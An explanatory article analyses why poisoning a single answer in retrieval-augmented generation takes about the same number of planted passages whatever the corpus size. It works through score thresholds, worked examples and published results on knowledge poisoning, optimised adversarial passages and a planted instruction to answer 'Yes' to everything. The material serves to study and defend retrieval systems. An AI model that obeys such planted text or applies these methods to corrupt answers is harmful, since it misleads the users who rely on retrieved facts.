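# Why the cost of poisoning one retrieved answer barely depends on corpus size

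## How retrieval-augmented answering works and how poisoning cost is counted

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches a few passages from a collection of text, called the corpus, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) because, when a model relies only on its weights, developers cannot easily update its facts and users cannot easily see where an answer came from. With RAG, an operator can update the facts the model draws on by changing the corpus, and a user can look up the passages. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity work along these lines, as do many company chatbots that answer from internal documents.

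Anyone who can add text to the corpus can try to change an answer, an attack that researchers call knowledge poisoning. One to five passages are usually enough to change the answer to a single chosen question. That number hardly changes between a corpus of a hundred thousand passages and one of many millions, because of how a RAG system picks the few passages that the model reads.

### From question to answer

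Before anyone asks a question, the operator gathers documents and cuts them into passages, the units that the system can fetch. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Other systems use longer passages that overlap, so that a fact at a boundary appears whole in at least one. The corpus size, N, is the number of passages that the retriever can choose from.

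A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (768 in Karpukhin and colleagues' system). Developers train the encoder on many questions, each paired with a passage that answers it and some that do not, adjusting it until the right pairs score higher than the wrong ones. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A useful passage names the actor who played the villain Sauron but never uses the words "bad guy". A retriever that matches words would struggle to find that passage, while one that compares embeddings can connect "bad guy" with "villain".

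When a question arrives, an encoder embeds it too, and the retriever compares the result with the stored passages. The usual comparison is a dot product. If the question's embedding is u and the passage's is v, the similarity score is

s = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₇₆₈v₇₆₈

Some systems use the cosine instead, which is the same sum after both lists have been scaled to length one.

The score depends on the question and on that one passage, and on nothing else in the corpus. Karpukhin and colleagues chose this form for speed. A network that reads question and passage together can judge relevance more finely, but it would have to run afresh on every passage for every question, whereas embeddings can sit ready in an index. A side effect matters a good deal for poisoning: if the operator adds a million passages, every passage already in the corpus keeps exactly the score it had. Only its rank can change.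 (Older word-matching methods such as BM25 are slightly different, because they weight each word by how rare it is across the corpus, so their scores drift a little as the corpus grows.)

The retriever then keeps the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. The operator sets k, and it is small. Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10, and Karpukhin and colleagues mention 20 to 100 as typical, from a corpus of 21 million passages. k doesn't have to rise with N, because it is limited by how much text the model can usefully read. Large systems use an index to find the highest scores approximately, which takes far less time than computing every score.

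In the last step, the system puts the top-k passages into the prompt with the question, and the model answers. Passages outside the top-k don't affect that answer.

Current systems add stages to this process. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) first rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries, then re-ranks the retrieved passages with a slower model. It also tells the answering model to abstain if the evidence is insufficient. These stages can make an attacker's work harder or easier by changing which passages make the final list, but the list stays short.

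### What the attacker can do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack that the rest of the literature builds on. The attacker picks a target question and a wrong answer to it, which in the paper's running example are "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker then writes a few passages for that question and gets them into the corpus. These are the planted passages, and all the others are clean.

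The attacker in this set-up is fairly weak. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the corpus, inspect the language model or send it questions. In their black-box setting, the attacker also has no access to the retriever. In their white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic where an operator uses a published encoder, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), who study a version with one planted document per question in *ToxicRAG*, specify that the attacker can add documents but cannot delete or modify clean ones, and cannot alter the retriever, the model or the user's query. Every clean passage that would have led to the right answer therefore remains in the corpus with its old score.

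According to Zou and colleagues, an attacker can add text to a corpus that draws on open sources by editing Wikipedia or putting up a website for a crawler to find, and an employee can add a file to a company's document store. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular deployment would let poisoned text in.

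On the open web, publishing one page can be enough to poison an answer. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He changed nobody else's page, yet Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, he told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The subject was easy because no honest article on it existed to compete with his. A Business Insider reporter later tried to take the title by publishing her own article, but it didn't work. Germain guesses that this was because several other pages had repeated his claim by then.

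Unlike training-data poisoning, this attack leaves the model unchanged and alters only the text it retrieves. It also targets a question the attacker knows beforehand, whereas some attackers want to influence questions they cannot predict, such as anything a user might ask about a certain company. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by this distinction and places PoisonedRAG among those on fixed, known questions. Knowing the question is a large advantage because the attacker can write the passage around it.

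### Two conditions and two success rates

Zou and colleagues argue that a planted passage must meet two conditions to work. The retrieval condition requires the passage to be in the top-k for the target question once it has joined the corpus, and the generation condition requires it to lead the model to the attacker's answer. They test the generation condition by giving the model only the planted passage as context and checking whether the model produces the wrong answer.

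The attacker needs one text that meets both conditions, though either is easy to meet alone. A passage that only repeats the target question would score very high but contain no answer. A smooth news item about Tim Cook's new job might lead the model to give the attacker's answer, but only if its wording is close enough to the question for it to be retrieved.

The paper calls both conditions necessary, which slightly overstates the second, that a planted passage must persuade the model on its own. The attacker needs the model to give the wrong answer after reading all top-k passages, including the clean ones. A passage that persuades the model on its own has a better chance of doing so alongside others, but it can still fail, and several passages that each fail alone might succeed together. The number of clean passages the model reads depends on k and on how many passages the attacker plants.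 If k = 5, an attacker who plants five passages can fill the entire list, but one who plants a single passage leaves room for four clean ones, some of which may well give the right answer.

Corpus size affects retrieval because the planted passage is ranked against all N clean passages. The model then receives k passages whether N is a thousand or a billion, so a larger corpus can affect generation only through the quality of the clean passages retrieved alongside the planted one.

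The retrieval rate is the share of target questions for which at least one planted passage reaches the top-k. The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

Papers use other names for the retrieval rate, and some measure slightly different quantities. The hit rate (HR@k) in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) is the retrieval rate as defined above. So is Poison@k in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026), when averaged over questions. Zou and colleagues instead report the fraction of the top-k that is planted and the fraction of planted passages that reach the top-k. In their default set-up both fractions have a denominator of five, so they are equal. They are stricter than the retrieval rate. If one of five planted passages reaches the top five for every question, the retrieval rate is 100% and their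 figure is 20%.

Measured attack success also depends on how replies are judged. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the reply contains the target answer as a string, so a reply that rejects the false answer, such as "Sam Altman, not Tim Cook", would also count. They checked this rule against their own reading of the replies. Qian reports a second figure, using another language model to judge whether the reply endorses the false answer. When an attack fails, the model may decline to answer rather than give the correct answer, and Pereira and colleagues record that outcome separately.

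### Counting passages and counting shares

Poisoning cost can mean either the number of planted passages per target question, called the poison budget, or the planted passages' share of the corpus. Within a single corpus, each measure determines the other, but the same poison budget is a smaller share of a larger corpus.

By default, Zou and colleagues plant five passages per question in the corpora of three standard question-answering benchmarks. The Natural Questions and HotpotQA corpora come from Wikipedia, and the MS-MARCO corpus comes from web pages found through Bing. The table adds the full Wikipedia collection of Karpukhin and colleagues for scale. Its last column shows how many passages an attacker would need to make up the same share of each corpus as five passages do in Natural Questions.

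| Corpus | Clean passages | Share taken by five planted passages | Passages needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.00019% | 5 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.00010% | about 10 |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.00006% | about 16 |
| Wikipedia in 100-word blocks | 21,015,324 | 0.00002% | about 39 |

An attacker moving from the first corpus to the last would have to write nearly eight times as many passages if success depended on their share of the corpus, but only the same five if it depends on their number. In the second case, the percentage falls only because the corpus is larger, so a lower percentage doesn't make the attack weaker or more impressive.

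The poisoned share of a corpus is also misleading because it depends on how many questions an experiment attacks at once. Qian plants one document per question, both in a corpus of 361,000 passages and in one of 21 million, and computes the share from the documents for all 3,452 questions together. Those documents make up roughly 1% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

N also needs checking, because a benchmark's published size is not always the size of the corpus that an experiment searched. Lu and colleagues take their questions from the same three benchmarks, but in their main runs they index only the clean passages tied to the 100 questions they sampled. For Natural Questions, the index held between 115 and 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the passages the retriever searched were poisoned. They disclose this and warn against reading the results as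 retrieval over millions of documents.

The number of poisoned passages is the natural measure of an attacker's effort, because each passage takes work to write and insert regardless of the corpus's size. The poisoned share of the corpus matters more to a defender who inspects it by sampling. Someone who reads 10,000 random passages has just under a 2% chance of finding at least one of five planted in Natural Questions, and about a 0.6% chance in MS-MARCO. A larger corpus therefore helps the attacker by making planted passages harder to find through sampling.

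A retriever sorts passages by score, so millions of passages about football or tax law do not push down a planted passage about who runs OpenAI. Most people first guess that a few false passages matter less in a larger corpus, which would be true if the model read passages drawn at random. With five planted passages and five drawn, the chance of drawing at least one planted passage would be about 1 in 107,000 for Natural Questions, which has about three million passages, and 1 in 354,000 for MS-MARCO, which has about nine million. To keep the same odds, the attacker would have to plant passages in proportion to the size of the corpus.

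A larger corpus could still make poisoning harder if it contains more clean passages about the target question, since some of them may match it very closely. When the system retrieves the top k passages, a single planted passage is included only if fewer than k clean passages score above it. Whether a larger corpus raises the attacker's cost therefore depends on how high the top few clean passages score and how fast those scores rise as the corpus size N increases.

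## The score a planted passage has to beat

Take one target question and sort the clean passages by their similarity score for it. Call the highest score t₁, the second highest t₂, and so on. With nothing planted, the retriever returns the k passages that score t₁ to tₖ. The lowest of those scores, tₖ, is the threshold. A single planted passage with score s enters the top-k exactly when

s > tₖ

This follows from counting the clean passages that score higher than the planted one. If s is above tₖ, there are at most k − 1 of them, so the planted passage ranks k-th or better. If s is below tₖ, there are at least k of them, so it ranks (k + 1)-th or worse. Ties depend on how the software orders equal scores. When the planted passage enters the top k, the clean passage that scored tₖ drops out.

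The margin is s − tₖ, the planted passage's score minus the threshold. If it is positive, the retriever returns the passage. It also measures how far the threshold could rise before the retriever stopped returning the passage. Margins can only be compared within one retriever, because cosine scores lie between −1 and 1 while dot products can be any size.

Corpus size N does not appear in the condition, so it can affect the outcome only by changing tₖ, the score of one particular clean passage.

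Researchers write this condition in several ways. Qian requires the planted document's rank to be k or better. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, a study of how attackers can push a chosen text into search results, require its similarity to the question to exceed that of the k-th ranked passage. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, plant hidden instructions instead of false facts, but their text has to get past the retriever in the same way. They print the condition as

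f(x) > min{τ : |{D ∈ 𝒟 : sim(E(D), E(q)) > τ}| ≤ K}

Here f(x) is the planted text's score, K is the number of documents retrieved, and the right-hand side is the lowest cut-off τ that at most K clean documents exceed. This is off by one, and "at most K" should be "at most K − 1". With K = 5, the lowest cut-off that at most five documents exceed is the sixth-highest score, and a planted text that beats only that score ranks sixth and is not retrieved. The corrected formula matches the paper's remark that K = 1 gives the highest clean score, and its later definition of a corpus's competition level as the score of the K-th ranked clean document.

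### Why off-topic passages change nothing

If an operator adds clean passages that all score below tₖ, the kth-highest score for a question, the retriever still returns the same k passages for that question, however many the operator adds. A planted passage then has the same score to beat, so poisoning the answer takes no more effort than before.

Suppose the operator adds one such passage. Existing passages keep their scores, so the k clean passages that scored tₖ or more still outscore the new one. The new passage therefore ranks k + 1 or worse and isn't retrieved, and planted passages can only push it further down. The old passages keep their order, so the same k are retrieved as before. The threshold is also unchanged, so the same argument applies however many such passages the operator adds.

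Database engineers have used this property for years to save work. *Continuous Monitoring of Top-K Queries over Sliding Windows* (Mouratidis, Bakiras and Papadias, 2006) describes software that keeps a running list of the k highest-scoring records in a fast data stream, such as the largest traffic flows through a network. The paper defines a query's influence region as the range of possible records that would outscore the current k-th result. A record that arrives outside this region cannot change the list, so the software tracks only the parts of the data that overlap the region. *Efficient Maintenance of Materialized Top-k Views* (Yi, Yu and colleagues) calls a change to a record outside the list "ignorable" if the record's new value is still below the lowest value on the list.

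Adding a clean passage never lowers the threshold, tₖ, and raises it only if the passage's score, x, is above tₖ. The new threshold is then x or tₖ₋₁, whichever is lower, so a single addition cannot raise it above tₖ₋₁, even if the passage matches the question perfectly. When k = 1, there is no tₖ₋₁, and the threshold becomes x.

Deleting a clean passage from the top-k can lower the score a planted passage has to beat, because the passage ranked k + 1 moves up and its lower score becomes the threshold. Yi and colleagues treat this as the computationally heavy case for a database, since the software may have to search the whole table for a replacement. The deletion also gives the planted passage more margin without any work by the attacker. The attacker in these studies can't delete clean passages, but an operator who prunes old pages might do so and help the attacker unintentionally.

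The proof requires scores that stay fixed as the corpus grows, but BM25 scores change because they depend on word rarity and average document length across the corpus. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed this effect by computing both statistics once, on the clean corpus, and keeping them fixed as they added poisoned documents.

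They also tested a hybrid retriever, which merges a BM25 list with a second list by adding up 1/(60 + rank) for each document across the two. A new document that ranks high in only one list pushes others down in that list, which can reorder the merged results when scores are close, even though the new document isn't among them. A document that lands far down both lists still changes nothing. Indexes that skip some comparisons to save time are another exception, since they can miss a passage that scores above the threshold.

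### A worked example

Suppose a corpus holds 100,000 clean passages and k = 5. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", let the ten highest clean scores be

0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71, 0.67, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48

The threshold is the fifth-highest score among the clean passages, 0.74. An attacker plants one passage that scores 0.81, which beats the threshold by 0.07. Two clean passages score higher, so the planted passage ranks third and pushes out the clean passage that scored 0.74.

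The operator now adds a million passages about football, cooking and tax law, none of which scores above 0.45 for this question. The operator then adds three passages about OpenAI's management, which score 0.88, 0.79 and 0.76, and finally two more, which score 0.87 and 0.84.

| Stage | Clean passages | Five highest clean scores | Threshold | Rank of planted passage | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
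| Start | 100,000 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.74 | 3 | 0.07 |
| After a million off-topic passages | 1,100,000 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.74 | 3 | 0.07 |
| After three on-topic passages | 1,100,003 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.79 | 4 | 0.02 |
| After two more on-topic passages | 1,100,005 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.84, 0.83 | 0.83 | 6 | −0.02 |

The million off-topic passages make the corpus eleven times larger but have no effect on this question, and they would have had none even if the best of them had scored 0.73.

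The first three on-topic passages raise the threshold by 0.05, but only the one at 0.88 moves the planted passage down a place. The one at 0.79 scores above the old threshold but below the planted passage, so it reduces the planted passage's margin without changing its rank. The one at 0.76 would have raised the original threshold, but it has no effect once the other two are added.

At the start, three more clean passages scoring above 0.81 would have pushed the planted passage out of the top five. The five on-topic additions include three such passages (0.88, 0.87 and 0.84), so the planted passage drops to sixth. Whether a real corpus gains passages like these as it grows depends on what the new documents are about.

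### Planting several passages

When an attacker plants several passages, each additional one must beat a higher threshold to reach the top k. If the planted passages are ranked from highest score to lowest, the j-th has j − 1 planted passages above it, leaving room for at most k − j clean ones. It therefore reaches the top k exactly when its score exceeds tₖ₋ⱼ₊₁. The best planted passage must beat tₖ, the same threshold as for a single planted passage, and the second best must beat tₖ₋₁. To fill all k places, the weakest of k planted passages must beat t₁, the highest clean score in the corpus.

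Go back to the original 100,000 passages and suppose the attacker plants five.

| Planted passage | Its score | Score it has to beat | In the top five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.81 | t₅ = 0.74 | yes |
| Second | 0.79 | t₄ = 0.77 | yes |
| Third | 0.78 | t₃ = 0.80 | no |
| Fourth | 0.76 | t₂ = 0.83 | no |
| Fifth | 0.75 | t₁ = 0.86 | no |

All five planted passages score above 0.74, so any one of them would have been retrieved if the attacker had planted it alone. With all five in the corpus, only two are retrieved. If the attacker rewrote all five to score 0.81, three would be retrieved, because two clean passages still score higher. Planting fifty passages that score 0.81 would also get only three retrieved.

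Whether any planted passage is retrieved depends only on the highest-scoring one. Extra passages raise the retrieval rate only if one of them scores higher than the first. They mainly displace clean passages from what the model reads.

Sung and colleagues' measurements show this pattern. They planted one, three or five documents per question, each containing the full question, and looked at the top ten results of their hybrid retriever. On SciFact, a fact-checking benchmark with 5,183 documents, a single planted document reached the top ten for every question, so adding more could not raise the retrieval rate. The share of questions with at least one relevant clean document in the top ten fell from 66.3% before poisoning to 64.7% with one planted document, 59.3% with three and 54.7% with five. On NFCorpus, a biomedical benchmark, going from one planted document to five raised the retrieval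 rate only from 88.9% to 91.0%.

The list holds only k passages, so planting more than k cannot add anything to it. Zou and colleagues set k to 5 and varied the number of passages planted per question. They found that attack success rose up to five passages, then levelled off.

By the same counting, m planted passages can remove at most m clean passages from the top-k, whatever the size of the corpus. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) uses this to prove a guarantee for a simple classifier that labels an input by a vote among its k most similar training examples. Poisoning S examples changes at most S of those k neighbours, so no label can gain or lose more than S votes. If the correct label leads by four votes to one, a single poisoned example can only narrow the result to 3–2, but two can reverse it. The guarantee depends on the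 lead in votes, not on the number of training examples. It doesn't carry over fully to RAG, because a language model doesn't count votes and one persuasive passage might outweigh four correct ones.

### If the passages came from a random draw

If the system drew its k passages at random, each of the N + m passages in the poisoned corpus would have a k/(N + m) chance of selection, so the expected number of planted passages in the draw would be

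km/(N + m)

If the retriever picked k passages at random, the attacker would need to plant m = N/(k − 1) passages to expect one among them. With k = 5 and the 2,681,468 clean passages of Natural Questions, that is about 670,000 planted passages, or one in every five passages in the enlarged corpus. MS-MARCO would require about 2.2 million, and the full Wikipedia collection about 5.3 million. When the retriever ranks passages by score instead, one planted passage is enough in each corpus if it scores above the threshold there.

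Sung and colleagues ran two conditions that show how far ranking departs from a random draw. In the first, they added to SciFact only the five documents written for the question being tested. In the second, they added the planted documents for all 300 questions at once. The table compares the BM25 results, with word statistics fixed, to what a random draw of ten documents would give.

| Planted documents in the corpus | Share of the corpus | Expected in a random ten | Average found in the top ten |
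|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all for the question under test | 0.10% | 0.01 | 5.00 |
| 1,500, for 300 questions | 22.45% | 2.2 | 6.22 |

The planted share rose more than 200-fold, while the number of planted documents in the top ten rose by about a quarter. Each question has only five planted documents of its own, so any others in its top ten must have been written for other questions and happened to score well on this one. The paper warns that the first condition is "not random corruption at the same corpus fraction". Five random bad documents among 5,000 would almost never reach a given question's top ten.

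### Aiming at a threshold the attacker cannot see

An attacker who can't read the corpus doesn't know tₖ, so they can't calculate the margin in advance. Chang and colleagues prove that finding a text that beats the unknown threshold is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. They therefore set the easier goal of finding a text whose score is within some tolerance ε of s*, the highest score achievable at a given length. Any such text will be retrieved as long as s* − tₖ is at least ε. The larger this potential margin, the further a text can fall short of s* and still be retrieved.

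Ben-Tov and Sharif also drop the threshold from their calculation, partly because the attacker can't see the corpus and partly because the corpus may keep changing. Their method instead makes the planted text as similar as possible to the questions it targets. They tested this approach on attacks that used one planted passage against many questions about a single concept. As the similarity rose during optimisation, the passage appeared in the top ten for more questions that the attacker had not seen.

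In both methods, the attacker maximises s without using N or any clean passage's score. The attacker would therefore do the same work, and could write the same passage, for a corpus of a hundred thousand passages or ten million. A passage that succeeds in the smaller corpus also succeeds in the larger one unless the additional clean passages raise tₖ above its score.

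## How that score changes as the corpus grows

The effect of a larger corpus on the threshold depends on what the new passages are about. Off-topic growth adds passages unrelated to the target question. The encoder gives nearly all of them low scores, but among many millions a few will score fairly high by chance, and enough of those would raise the threshold. On-topic growth adds passages about the question's subject, which the encoder was trained to score high. Whether a passage is on-topic depends on the question, so tax rulings are off-topic for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" but on-topic for a question about capital gains.

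### A model of off-topic growth

Suppose that every clean passage is unrelated to the question, and that its score is an independent draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Out of N draws, about k will exceed the value that a single draw exceeds with probability k/N. The threshold therefore sits close to that value:

tₖ ≈ μ + zσ, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/N)

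The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations above the mean. If k = 5 and N = 100,000, one draw in 20,000 exceeds the threshold, which lies 3.89 standard deviations above the mean. The table repeats the calculation for larger corpora. Its last column assumes that σ is 0.05 on the cosine scale, a round number chosen for illustration, not measured.

| Clean passages | Draws that exceed the threshold | z | Rise in threshold since 100,000 |
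|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 3.89 | – |
| 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 4.42 | 0.026 |
| 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 4.89 | 0.050 |
| 21 million | 1 in 4.2 million | 5.04 | 0.057 |
| 100 million | 1 in 20 million | 5.33 | 0.072 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 200 million | 5.73 | 0.092 |
| 2.6 billion | 1 in 520 million | 5.89 | 0.100 |

Growing the corpus from 100,000 passages to the 21 million of the full Wikipedia collection, a 210-fold increase, raises the threshold by about 1.15 standard deviations, or 0.057. The rise is slow because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. For large N, z grows roughly like √(2 ln(N/k)), so each tenfold increase in N adds a little less than the one before. Going from 100,000 to a million passages adds 0.53 standard deviations, while going from 100 million to a billion adds 0.40.

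If a planted passage beats the threshold by 0.10, or two standard deviations, in the corpus of 100,000, it would take about 2.6 billion unrelated passages to push it out, some 26,000 times the original corpus. If it had beaten the threshold by only 0.03, growth to about 1.4 million passages would be enough.

The result is also very sensitive to σ, because it depends on the margin divided by σ. If σ were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the margin of 0.10 would be gone after a hundredfold increase in the corpus, to about ten million passages. If σ were 0.025, the margin would last into the quadrillions of passages. The 2.6 billion figure is therefore best read as an example of the arithmetic, and applying it to a particular encoder would require measuring the spread of that encoder's scores.

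### Where the model fails

A cosine cannot exceed 1, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit. An early study of large indexes by Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, contains a formula that respects the bound. They imagine passage embeddings scattered evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, with the relevant passage at an angle θ from the question. An unrelated passage outscores the relevant one if it falls inside the cap of that angular radius around the question, which happens with probability

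P = ½ I_sin²θ((d − 1)/2, ½)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function for areas of this kind. With n passages in the index, the chance that at least one unrelated passage wins is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ⁻¹.

P, the chance that a random passage outscores the relevant one, falls steeply as the number of dimensions d rises. If the relevant passage has a cosine of 0.3 with the question, about 1 in 3,700 random passages outscores it in 128 dimensions, and about 1 in 10¹⁷ in 768. The formula implies that a modern encoder could index the whole web without an accidental match, but Reimers and Gurevych found far more errors than it predicts. They attribute the gap to real encoders crowding texts into a small part of the space, which leaves unrelated texts much closer together than if they were spread evenly.

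The rise also depends on the shape of the tail. If high background scores thinned out exponentially instead of normally, with the same steepness at N = 100,000, each tenfold increase in corpus size would add the same amount to the highest score. Raising it by two standard deviations would then take a 3,800-fold increase, to 380 million passages instead of 2.6 billion. The scores are also not independent, which slows the rise. Corpora are full of near-copies, and a thousand near-copies of one page give little more chance of a high score than the page itself.

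A more basic fault is that the highest scores in a real search mostly don't come from unrelated passages. Researchers in information retrieval have long treated a list of scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for relevant documents and one for the rest. In *Surprise*, Bahri, Zheng and colleagues (2020) use this to decide where to cut off a list of results. They fit a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to the upper scores of the non-relevant documents. Before fitting, they drop the very highest scores for as long as doing so improves the fit, because those probably belong to relevant documents. They then rate each result by how improbable its score would be for a non-relevant document. They found that the score that marks a relevant result varies a lot between questions.

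So when the corpus covers a question well, the fifth-highest score belongs to a related passage, and the normal model describes only the unrelated passages that score lower. The model gives a lower bound for the threshold, equal to the score that unrelated text would reach if the corpus contained nothing on the subject.

### What happens to relevant passages in a larger index

A relevant clean passage, like a planted one, drops out of the top-k when k other passages outscore it. Studies of how search quality declines in large indexes therefore also measure how fast the threshold rises, although their authors were not studying attacks.

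Reimers and Gurevych tested what happens when a corpus grows only by off-topic text. For 6,980 real search queries from MS MARCO, they indexed the relevant passages along with up to 100 million strings of random letters and spaces. They counted the queries for which at least one random string outranked the relevant passage. They repeated the test on 1,772 questions from Natural Questions with Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. That retriever reads each passage together with a title, so they put either a random string or a real Wikipedia title in front of the random text.

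| Random passages in the index | MS MARCO encoder, 768 dimensions | Karpukhin and colleagues' encoder, random titles | Karpukhin and colleagues' encoder, real titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.12% | 0.17% | 2.48% |
| 1 million | 3.32% | 0.28% | 5.59% |
| 10 million | 5.09% | 0.34% | 9.31% |
| 100 million | 7.03% | 0.51% | 12.08% |

When the number of random strings grew a thousandfold, the MS MARCO encoder ranked one above the relevant passage for about five more queries in a hundred. This is a real weakness in the encoder, since BM25 never made that mistake. But for 93% of the queries, none of the 100 million random strings scored higher than the relevant passage. The test is also stricter than the retrieval condition with k = 5, which fails only if at least five strings score higher.

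The title columns show how the two kinds of growth differ. A hundred thousand passages with real titles displaced the relevant passage for about five times as many questions as 100 million passages with random titles. When the titles came only from the articles that answer the test questions, 100,000 passages displaced it for 4.18% of questions. The body text was gibberish throughout, so a few words of subject matter in the title raised scores more than a thousandfold increase in volume did.

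Real passages lower retrieval accuracy far more than random strings do. In another experiment, Reimers and Gurevych started with the relevant MS MARCO passages and added others at random until the index held all 8.8 million. They scored each query by one divided by the rank of the relevant passage, or zero if it ranked below tenth. The average for their best encoder fell from 0.91 at 10,000 passages to 0.79 at 100,000, 0.56 at a million and 0.29 at 8.8 million. Part of that drop is an artefact, because MS MARCO usually labels one passage per query as relevant even when others answer it equally well. But any passage that outscores a planted one pushes it down, regardless of how annotators labelled it.

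Later studies also found that performance falls as the search covers more text. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), the retriever missed the right passage far more often when the pool of candidates for 143 HotpotQA questions grew from ten passages to the full corpus. The size of the drop depends on the retriever. *M-RAG* (2026) measured answer quality on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, as the search widened from the one right document to the whole collection. An ordinary system that embeds fixed-size passages kept 54.7% of its score, while one that searched short semantic keys kept 88.8%.

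### Why a few related passages outweigh millions of others

The model can also include passages related to the question. If the scores of unrelated passages have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.49 with 100,000 of them and 0.55 with 21 million. Adding 20 passages on the question's subject, with a mean score of 0.65 and the same standard deviation, raises the threshold to roughly 0.68, because about five of the 20 will score above that. The operator would need hundreds of trillions of unrelated passages to raise it as far.

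Enough on-topic growth can erase a planted passage's margin. Suppose related passages multiply at the same rate as the rest of the corpus, so that a 210-fold increase turns the 20 related passages into 4,200. The threshold then rises from 0.68 to about 0.80, which is twice the rise from the same increase in unrelated text and would push out a planted passage with a margin of 0.10. For narrow factual questions, related passages probably don't multiply this fast in most corpora, because a collection that grows by adding new subjects gains few passages on the old ones. Growth could come closer to this rate at a company that keeps filing reports on the same projects, or in a news archive that follows one story for years.

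In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) studied this kind of growth at the Wyoming Department of Transportation, whose chatbot answers from construction manuals, crash reports and similar files. They kept 32 questions and the 16 documents that answer them fixed, then added randomly chosen documents from the same agency, with k = 10.

| Documents | Approximate passages | Share of the top ten from the right documents | Share of the right documents found |
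|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10,000 | 83% | 100% |
| 54 | 20,000 | 76% | 98% |
| 200 | 57,000 | 56% | 93% |
| 700 | 136,000 | 36% | 84% |
| 1,128 | 218,000 | 28% | 75% |

As the corpus grew from 54 documents to 1,128, the number of passages grew about elevenfold, and passages from other documents went from taking between two and three of the top ten places to taking seven. Reimers and Gurevych's random strings had a much smaller effect over a thousandfold increase. The added files covered different categories, but all dealt with roads in one state in the same official vocabulary, so many scored well on questions they didn't answer. Categories with little text tended to lose the most places. On questions about the design manual, which supplies 1.6% of the passages, other categories took about half of the top ten, compared with a tenth on questions about the larger construction manual. Subedi and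 colleagues found the same tendency across the records of seven state transport agencies.

New documents can also bring new answers. *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) enlarged the corpora behind several question-answering benchmarks and found that the retrieved passages contained the right answer more often as the corpora grew. This doesn't contradict the Wyoming result, because Subedi and colleagues held the set of documents that answered the question fixed, while *Less LLM, More Documents* let it grow with the corpus. In both cases, the new passages that reached the top of the list raised the threshold.

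### Eleven corpora compared

Chang and colleagues tested retrieval across 11 corpora from BEIR, a standard collection of search benchmarks. The paper lists sizes from 26,000 documents for SciDocs, a set of scientific papers, to 8.8 million for MS MARCO. In each corpus, they sampled 100 questions, planted one text per question and checked whether it was among the top five results. The text was an instruction to reply "Yes" whatever the user had asked. They planted it in three forms: alone, with the target question in front, and with a short string of words in front. An automated search that needed only the encoder's output chose those words to raise the similarity score.

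The bare instruction never reached the top five for any question in any of the 11 corpora. It was unrelated to the users' questions, so it scored like other off-topic text, and even a corpus of 26,000 documents had enough higher-scoring passages to keep it out.

With the chosen words in front, the retriever returned the text for nearly every question in seven of the corpora, including FEVER, a fact-checking corpus with 5.4 million documents, HotpotQA, with 5.2 million, and the small SciDocs. For MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, the search needed a longer string, and retrieval then typically exceeded 80%. Putting the question itself in front worked less well, and on ArguAna it succeeded only about 20% of the time.

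Chang and colleagues saw no correlation between corpus size and the success of their attack. They cite MS MARCO and FEVER as being just as vulnerable as NFCorpus, a small medical collection. MS MARCO is a weak example, since they also list it among the harder corpora. FEVER and ArguAna make a better comparison, because the attack succeeded almost completely on FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, while ArguAna, which the paper lists at 87,000, was harder to attack. Still, results from eleven corpora that differ in subject, question length and much else can't rule out a weak effect of size, especially when so many are close to 100%. Some of the listed sizes may also be wrong. The paper gives SciFact 52,000 documents, ten times the 5,183 that Sung and colleagues reported for the same benchmark. If that is an error, the small corpora are even smaller and the range of sizes is wider than the paper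 claims.

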